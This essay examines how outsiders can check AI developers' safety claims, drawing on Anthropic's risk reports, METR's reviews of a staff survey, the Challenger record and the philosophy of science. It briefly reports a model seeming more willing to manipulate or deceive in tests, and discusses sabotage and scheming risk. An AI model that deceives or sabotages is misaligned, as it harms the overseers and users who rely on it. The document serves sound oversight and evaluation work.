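# Institutional scepticism and independent testing of AI developers' safety claims

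## What is a developer's safety claim, and who checks it?

Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, regularly publish statements about how dangerous those systems are. A safety claim is a developer's statement that the risk from a system, or from the way people build and use it, is below a stated level. The level may be a word, such as "very low", or a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the company's published safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Most claims appear either in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it, or in a periodic risk report, in which the developer argues how large the risks from its systems are.

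Outsiders depend heavily on these documents. AI companies have supplied most of the known details about the technology and its risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the US administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than the law requires, which is why many of the examples below are Anthropic's.

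### Four kinds of claim

The simplest safety claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If it had, the company would have had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

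In January 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies had justified releases by pointing to low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. But scores were rising fast. Lab-Bench, a test of biology skills, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score removes the reason for thinking a model harmless, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Anthropic's admission thirteen months later suggests he was nearly right, at least about AI research.

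Once a model can do harm, its developer has to argue that it won't. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions that the model takes largely on its own, without a malicious user. The company called this risk low but not negligible, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported. But its researchers had found that in certain test environments, when told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, the model seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. A claim about a model's behaviour therefore rests on a judgement about how well its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in ordinary use.

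Claims about safeguards concern the barriers around a model. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are filters that block attempts to get help with biological weapons, and its safety framework promises to keep them at least as robust as the first set it deployed. But even robust filters give no protection when they are off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web based on the company's own August 2026 risk report, describes such a lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An expert attacking the public product would have found the filters working and would not have discovered the gap.

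Finally, a company may claim that it follows its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and listed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one domain could not establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it rewrote some of the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It may well have been right about the risk, but it was assessing its own compliance with rules that it could also change.

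### From test to release

The claim about Opus 4.6 and AI research shows how a test result leads to a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers generally work in two stages. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that in practice testing and repair alternate until the company decides on release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

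At Anthropic, two people make that decision. Under the version of its framework in force when Opus 4.6 came out, staff compiled a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. They sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the framework. The company launched the model in early February with a system card and published the fuller argument about sabotage on 10 February. It removed text from the public version that it considered commercially sensitive or useful to wrongdoers, but its technical staff could read the full version.

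Later that month Anthropic replaced the framework and began to issue risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, sets out the sequence:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the feedback, and decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release.
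4. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company.

The company needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's systems add little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. Risk reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model, so a release need not wait for one.

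In the first of these reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any domain was very low. The company gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, non-public material to check the argument. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic's conclusion could still be true, since METR was assessing the argument for it. METR published the review on 8 May, three months after customers had begun using the model.

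Anthropic's threshold for AI research no longer concerns entry-level work. The company now counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. "Doubling" means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale (computing power times algorithmic efficiency), a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. The wording covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

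On 5 November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. Someone who read only the system card would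 have got a rather different picture.

### What checking means, and who does it

People use "evaluation", "testing" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect how much each should reassure a reader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definitions. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, such as how many hacking exercises a model can solve. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment covers either or both. An evaluator can therefore measure a model carefully without checking whether the developer's published claim about it is true.

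An audit is more demanding. A qualified independent party with access to non-public information examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims against stated criteria. This produces assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim is true. Brundage and colleagues grade assurance on four levels, from level one, where the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, to level four, where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Most of what companies now call external testing therefore falls short of an audit in the financial sense.

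Checkers also differ in whether they work for the developer. Internal reviewers know the systems best and see the most, but they are judging their own employer's claims. Anthropic (2025) asked both its own Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside organisation, to review the draft of a pilot risk report. Both groups could read the passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic asked both whether withholding them was appropriate.

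Developers also bring in outsiders under contract, sometimes for a fee. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for them. They may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. They may test the same claim with methods they choose themselves, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or they may supply expertise and extra staff that the developer lacks. Only the first two uses test a claim. A specialist hired to build an extra biology exam, for example, is helping the developer with its own assessment. When developers announce that outsiders "tested" a model before release, they often don't specify which of these the outsiders did.

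Two such organisations recur throughout the literature. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, began in 2022 when Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should develop tests for AI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo Research, led by Marius Hobbhahn, specialises in scheming, the possibility that a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is using the model in-house. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), both organisations now have agreements to work at OpenAI as embedded evaluators, who are outsiders stationed within a developer.

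Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether frontier models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are. Its checks range from automated tests lasting a few days to several weeks of work by human experts, and a worrying result in the quick tests triggers the slower ones. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' testing before release has found safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI does not present its testing as certification, and its staff write in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science is too young to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

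### Why personal doubt is not enough

Institutional scepticism is doubt built into procedures and roles, so that somebody tests a claim whether or not any individual doubts it. Developers already have plenty of people with doubts. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI left him with the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". But one person's doubt covers only what that person worries about, and the developer loses it when that person has a change of mind or leaves the job.

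Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for wanting institutional scepticism. Members of close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. And a company racing to release a product presses its safety staff to examine less or approve sooner. In both cases, someone at the company has doubts, or would have them in a better atmosphere, and braver or less hurried staff might be enough to solve the problem.

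The missing filters are a harder case. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document of that name, Anthropic's staff had not noticed the gap. On that account, nobody lied or kept quiet about a concern. Staff believed the safeguard was running because they had put it in place, so encouraging them to speak up would have achieved nothing. A standing duty to check that the filters are on, for every route by which people reach the models, might have helped. The person responsible would have to do the check even when quite sure of the answer.

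Some of Anthropic's rules meet this standard. A risk report is due whether or not anyone is worried, and the company has promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, though the review covers only procedure, not whether the company's judgements were right. Other rules take effect only if someone has doubts. Staff can report breaches anonymously, but someone must first suspect a breach. The Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it had not done so for the August report. The policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic sincerely underrates a model and concludes that it is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require the review that might have caught the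 mistake. Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR in, but such invitations depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

Outside reviewers can still be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum maintains that they complement internal work and cannot replace it, since they rarely know a system as well as the developer's staff do. They may also be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. A check is useful if a false claim would probably fail it and a true one would probably pass, so a reviewer who objects to everything is as useless as one who approves everything. The question is how far rules fixed in advance, demands for evidence and outside testing can meet that standard when a developer's safety claim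 is wrong but everyone who made it believes it.

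## How much is staff confidence worth as evidence?

When the people who built an AI system say they are sure it is safe, an outsider learns something only if they would have been less sure had the system been unsafe. The outsider learns nothing about the system from an engineer who would feel confident either way, however honest and expert the engineer is. Outsiders therefore need to know how often staff feel confident about unsafe systems compared with safe ones.

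### What confidence does to the odds

In an invented example, one system in ten is unsafe, and staff are confident in 95% of the safe systems and 70% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, staff are confident in 855 of the 900 safe ones and 70 of the 100 unsafe ones. Of the 925 systems they are confident in, 7.6% are therefore unsafe. Someone who put the risk at 10% should lower the estimate to about 7.6% after hearing that the staff were confident.

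This is a small reduction in risk for the considered opinion of everyone who knows the system. The staff in the example do have some skill, since they notice trouble in 30% of unsafe systems and rarely raise a false alarm. But the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which staff feel confident about safe systems divided by the rate for unsafe ones. Here it is 95% divided by 70%, or about 1.36, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all. For staff confidence to bring the risk down to 1%, staff would have to notice trouble in more than 91% of unsafe systems.

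Staff doubts are much stronger evidence than staff confidence. In the example, staff have doubts about 45 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones, so a system they doubt has a 30 in 75, or 40%, chance of being unsafe. Their doubts therefore quadruple the original estimate, which their reassurance barely changed. A company that treats doubts as misunderstandings to clear up before it counts the votes discards the most useful evidence its staff can give.

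Asking more employees may not help much. If sixteen employees each had the error rates above and erred independently, sixteen confident answers would cut the risk from 10% to less than 0.1%. If all sixteen relied on the same test results and conversations, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the risk would stay close to 7.6%. Colleagues who work on one model in one company are probably closer to the second case, though nobody has measured how close.

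Nobody knows what the 70% figure would actually be for AI developers. Estimating it would take a record of cases in which staff were confident about a danger and it later became clear whether they were right. Other fields have such records.

### What NASA's engineers and managers believed

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss to be. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, gives estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years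 and expected to lose only one.

He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

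Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems that engineers already knew about and had not solved.

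The shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, Challenger and Columbia, or about 1 in 68. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right, the chance of losing at least two vehicles in 135 flights would have been about 39%. On the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure but too few to determine the true rate, which could have been anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550. NASA also changed the vehicle along the way. Neither loss started in the main engines, so the record doesn't show whose figures in the table were right.

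Feynman offered two explanations for why the managers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed their figure. The difference hardly matters to an outsider, because in both cases the managers would have given the same figure for a dangerous shuttle.

Feynman found that NASA often accepted a risk because earlier flights had taken the same risk and returned safely. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 on each flight, there would still have been a 79% chance that the first 24 flights all returned safely. The clean record was therefore only slightly more likely with a very safe shuttle than with a dangerous one, and should have raised confidence only slightly.

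NASA officials even took reassurance from damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had been eroding these seals, and on one earlier flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Similarly, a crack a third of the way through a new bridge's beam is not evidence that the bridge has strength to spare.

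### Are technical people better judges?

In the Challenger story, the Rocketdyne engineers, who had built the engines, were 33 times more optimistic than the engineers at Marshall, so the story doesn't show that developers should simply listen to their engineers. Physicists provide a larger sample of technical people judging their own work. They publish a measurement with an error bar, a range for how far off they think it could be, and later, more precise measurements show whether that range was wide enough.

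Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. They used a "surprise index", the share of cases in which the true value falls outside a range that the estimator was 98% sure of. A well-calibrated person, who is right about as often as they expect to be, should score 2%. In laboratory studies people typically scored between 20% and 40%. The physicists' error bars were also consistently too narrow, even though the physicists were careful, had good instruments, and knew that other laboratories would repeat their work.

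Youden (1961), a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, had already described how this happens in *Systematic errors in physical constants*. He noted that a laboratory usually bases its error bar on a series of its own observations, made under carefully controlled conditions, and that when two laboratories compared results, the results often differed by many times their stated errors. A laboratory that repeats a measurement with the same equipment learns how much its results scatter, but it can't detect an error that affects every repetition equally. Staff who test an AI model many times with the same methods have the same problem.

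Separate laboratories can also make the same error. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's accepted value. Anyone who took that agreement as independent confirmation would have become more confident in the wrong number.

The problem continued with newer instruments. Physicists now usually claim a discovery only when a result lies at least five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts, a rule they adopted after many weaker results failed to hold up. Chance alone should produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements and found disagreements of five standard deviations far more often than that.

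A research review quoted on the website Daily Speculations describes weather forecasters, who typically have several years' experience of putting probabilities on events, as quite well calibrated, while most other people overestimate how much they know. Forecasters can check a prediction of rain against the weather the next day and repeat this hundreds of times a year, but staff who judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe get no such practice.

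A trial that METR ran in 2025 comes closer to AI development. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Even after doing the work themselves, they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

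METR began a follow-up later that year, with newer tools. By then many programmers disliked working without AI and kept some tasks out of the study, which probably hid some of the largest gains. The new estimates suggested a speed-up, but with wide margins of error, and METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Programmers who now say that AI makes them faster may well be right, but an outsider can't learn much from hearing it, because the first group said the same when it was false.

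### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic relied on this kind of judgement in its February 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed in May. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company (L4 in its internal grading).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents five pieces of evidence, and the four that did not come from a staff survey gave little help:

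- On the harder part of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, Opus 4.6 solved on average about 21 of 45.
- On one internal set of AI research tasks, it was at or near the top of the scale for most tasks, so the set could no longer show how capable the model was.
- On a second internal set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so this test no longer ruled it out.
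- Anthropic's charts of how fast its models were improving suggested steady progress, but the company had low confidence in them.

The fifth was the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, with better tooling and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an L4 researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought the model met its threshold, a probability above 50%. They said the model couldn't manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Because they disagreed so much about how much the model was already helping them, their forecasts of what it could do in three months, with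 tools that didn't yet exist, are unlikely to be reliable.

METR obtained the wording of the survey and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have picked that answer, and so would someone who thought it was 45%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%. The question was suited to testing whether the probability was above the 50% threshold, but no set of answers to it could have supported Anthropic's further conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

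The count was also less clear than it looked, because five of the sixteen had at first given a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported in the model's system card that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the eleven whose answers implied lower risk. It was sensible to ask the five, since some of them may well have misread the question, but nobody would have found out if any of the eleven had misread it in the other direction.

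METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had still counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR (2026) rated the miscount a significant issue in the original version of its review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

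The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Its title included "ASL-4", Anthropic's label for the next level of danger and safeguards, and staff read in the opening that their answers were a main input on whether the company could rule that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answer scale and about whether staff were well calibrated, which it doubted because of its own experience with programmers.

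Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR pointed out that a model could speed up AI research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that danger would show up in AI research before fields such as biology or cyberwarfare. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument for it.

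METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Public use was much better evidence than the survey, since customers would probably have noticed and talked about it if the model could do a researcher's whole job. But this evidence accumulated only after the model's release in February, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model.

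Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had run out of useful tests and was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". He argued that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or find better tests. That rule seems right where the danger is large, although a test can be too easy, and staff who say so may be correct. Mowshowitz also thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was right, but expected the same process to become unreliable with later models. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company was calling the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

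### The case for trusting insiders

As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic's staff were right about Opus 4.6. They had used the model every day and could describe what it did badly. An outsider with a few weeks' access might have seen the high test scores and missed that it lost its way in week-long projects. METR considered Anthropic's private examples of the model's mistakes, together with other internal data, meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. The staff's observations were stronger evidence than their votes because outsiders can check reports of particular mistakes, unlike feelings of confidence.

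Insiders are also often the first to see a danger. *Feynman's Challenger appendix*, a blog post about the two shuttle losses, argues that NASA engineers recognised both the failing O-rings and the foam that broke off and struck Columbia, but that managers dismissed their concerns. A reviewer who came in for a month before launch could easily have missed both. On this view, a developer that wants better safety claims should give its engineers more say before it brings in anyone else.

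That is a good argument for taking insiders' warnings seriously, but a weaker one for relying on their reassurance. The engineers in both shuttle cases were valuable because they had doubts, and in the invented example doubt was also far more informative than confidence. At Anthropic, five of sixteen people gave an answer other than the lowest one. All five may have misunderstood, but an outsider deciding how worried to be about the model would have wanted to hear more about them than about the other eleven.

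Insiders can also be excellent checkers when checking is their job. Feynman was impressed by the group that verified the shuttle's flight software. It worked separately from the programmers, took an adversarial attitude to them, and tested the software as if it were a customer receiving the product. NASA treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced its cause. Feynman saw none of the gradual lowering of standards he had found with the boosters and engines. The verifiers were no less loyal to the programme than the managers who put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, but their job was to look for faults, and their tests were likely to reveal them.

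### Which uses of staff judgement survive

Developers can still get useful evidence from staff surveys by running them differently. METR recommended that Anthropic add an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also suggested neutral wording, a larger sample, and a statement of how long each person had used the model and with what kind of access. Readers could then at least distinguish staff who think the chance is 1% from staff who think it is 40%.

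Percentages also let us score people's forecasts. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.16. If it does happen, they score 0.96 and 0.36. Someone who keeps giving 2% to things that then happen will soon have a bad average. A forecast of "below 50%" is too vague to score this way.

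The survey about Opus 4.6 asked whether the model *could* be made into a replacement for a researcher within the following three months. Anthropic could have checked the answers in May only if someone had tried hard to build that replacement. Better questions would have answers that the developer will learn anyway, such as whether the model will finish a particular week-long project without help by a given date, or what the next model will score on a test that staff have not yet run. A few dozen such questions would show which employees' confidence matches their accuracy, and the developer could then give those employees' forecasts more weight.

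Scoring someone's forecasts is a poor way to check very small probabilities, because it takes too many forecasts. Feynman noted that if the chance of failure really were 1 in 100,000, NASA would need an inordinate number of flights to establish it. Even distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says 1% from one who says 1% when the right figure is 3% takes hundreds of forecasts. A good score on everyday questions shows that someone isn't wildly overconfident about those questions, but it doesn't show that they are right to put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000.

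Staff also need to be able to answer without worrying about who will read their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to give an unwelcome number, but with sixteen respondents a manager might still guess who gave it, and a completely anonymous forecast can't count towards anyone's forecasting record. Somebody outside the management line could instead hold the list that links names to answers, and put any follow-up questions to everybody.

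Finally, a developer can record and publish dissent by keeping the first answers, noting who changed their mind and why, and including any remaining disagreement in the result. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have reported that eleven of sixteen people initially put the chance below 50%, that four more did so after the company contacted them, and that one never directly answered.

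## How does science get reliable results from researchers who are sure they are right?

Physicists who measured the speed of light gave error bars that were too narrow, and for a while several laboratories agreed on the wrong value. Physics eventually got the number right, without the earlier physicists having to become more modest, because later researchers built different instruments, got different answers and argued about why. Since the 1940s sociologists and philosophers of science have tried to explain how a community can be more reliable than its members. Their explanations also suggest what to look for in an AI company that is sure of its safety claims.

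### Scepticism as a duty of the group

The sociologist Robert Merton's classic paper *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) describes four norms that scientists hold one another to. They judge a claim by criteria fixed beforehand, regardless of who makes it. They treat findings as common property. They work to advance knowledge and do not exploit their position for private gain. And they practise organised scepticism, which means they temporarily suspend judgement and examine beliefs by logic and evidence, even beliefs that other people consider beyond question.

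Merton wrote only about a page on organised scepticism, but his discussion of motives explains why a community might need it. He thought checking by fellow experts was a more plausible explanation for the apparent rarity of fraud in science than the honesty of scientists, which others had credited. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than anyone else. The institution of science could work whether scientists were motivated by fame, the good of humanity or idle curiosity, provided that colleagues would catch and punish false claims.

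Merton also observed that doctors and lawyers serve clients who can't judge their work, whereas scientists answer mainly to other scientists. When scientists deal mostly with lay people, he argued, they have more to gain from evading the norms, and the public often can't tell a genuine claim to expertise from a spurious one. The customers, journalists and officials who read an AI developer's system card are in much the same position as a doctor's patients.

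The philosopher Karl Popper went further and denied that science needs impartial scientists. idiolect's blog post *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in which Popper imagines a scientist who is certain that a theory is unassailable. The scientist's colleagues and competitors are unimpressed by this certainty and set out to challenge the theory.

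In a 1961 lecture, reprinted in *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (Adorno, Albert and colleagues, 1976), Popper called objectivity the social result of scientists' "mutual criticism". He thought nobody could remove a scientist's partisanship without also removing the scientist's humanity. In his view, competition between individuals and schools, publication in rival journals, and a state that tolerates free discussion make the results objective. If Popper was right, a company that lacks these things can't make up for them by hiring fair-minded people.

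However, Popper's theory is of little help to someone who has to decide whether a system is safe. He held that critics can refute a theory but can never show that it is true or even probable. A developer about to release a model needs to know more than that nobody has yet refuted its safety claim, because critics may not have tried very hard.

### Why rivals bother to check

Checking other people's work is tedious, so scientists need a reason to do it. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1988 that self-interest provides one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), his argument is that scientists want credit, which they get when others find their work useful and cite it. Researchers who build on a false result waste their time and risk their reputations, so they have selfish reasons to test what they rely on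 and to shun colleagues whose results prove unreliable.

This system deters cheats only if they expect to be caught. Suppose that a scientist who makes a false claim gains one unit of reputation if nobody finds out and loses nine if somebody does. The scientist then gains on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by John Ioannidis and colleagues showing that scientists rarely try to repeat one another's studies and that contradicted results persist in the literature. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before it was retracted. Merton may also have been too optimistic about fraud, since a community that was bad at finding it would also have had few known cases.

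The threat of a ruined reputation deters only people who suspect that their claims are false. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe doesn't expect to be exposed, so the threat won't make it check again. Hull's argument applies to sincere mistakes only because other people have something to gain by finding them. It isn't obvious who would gain in the AI industry. Customers would suffer from a dangerous model but mostly can't test for the danger, and a company that criticized a rival's risk assessment would invite criticism of its own.

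In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Michael Strevens argues that science works despite researchers' partisanship because of what he calls the iron rule. Scientists may argue for a theory in scientific publications only by appealing to observations and experiments, even if they privately believe it because it is beautiful or suits their religion. The rule forces people who would otherwise argue about philosophy to spend years on detailed measurements, which remain useful to their opponents.

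One of his examples is Arthur Eddington, who helped organise the British expeditions that photographed stars during the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge, and Newton's predicted about half as much. Eddington badly wanted Einstein to be right. When one of the telescopes gave a figure close to Newton's, he and his colleagues discounted it because the images were poor. But they published the figure and their reason for discounting it, so sceptics knew what to dispute, and astronomers could repeat the measurement at later eclipses. Those later measurements supported Einstein.

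Under the iron rule, Anthropic could not have argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe by reporting that none of 16 staff thought it met the threshold. It could have published the model's mistakes that led them to this view, and let others look for counterexamples. Strevens admits that the rule also excludes sensible arguments that don't rest on observation. This is usually acceptable in science, where researchers have decades to gather more data. But someone who warns of a danger that has not yet occurred may have only a theoretical argument, and a developer that ignored all such arguments before a release would be reckless. The rule is therefore better suited to a developer's reassurances than to other people's warnings.

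### When does passing a test count?

None of these accounts settles how much a claim gains by surviving criticism. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo offers a standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Under her minimal requirement, data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce such agreement and had little or no ability to find any flaws in the claim. She calls this situation "bad evidence, no test".

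Mayo also defends a positive counterpart, which Popper would not have accepted. If a test was highly capable of finding flaws in a claim and finds few or none, the result *is* evidence for the claim. Mayo (2024) defines the severity with which a claim passes a test as the probability that the test would have found the claim flawed if, and only if, it is flawed.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous help for fewer than 1% of disguised requests, which are worded to hide their purpose. A tester sends the model a random sample of disguised requests, and the claim passes if the model refuses them all. The table shows the chance that a false claim would fail this test.

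| Number of requests | If the model really helps 5% of the time | If it really helps 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Twenty refusals in a row are weak evidence for a developer's claim that its model helps with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A model that helps with 5% of them would still produce twenty straight refusals 36% of the time, and one that helps with 1% would do so 82% of the time. If the model refuses 300 in a row, the claim has passed a severe test, because a model that helps with 1% would do that only about 5% of the time.

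Now suppose the tester sends only blunt requests for weapon recipes, which the model always refuses. A model that helped with half of all disguised requests would still pass, whether the tester sent 300 blunt requests or 30,000, so the test has zero severity at any size. The result supports a claim about blunt requests, but not the claim the developer made.

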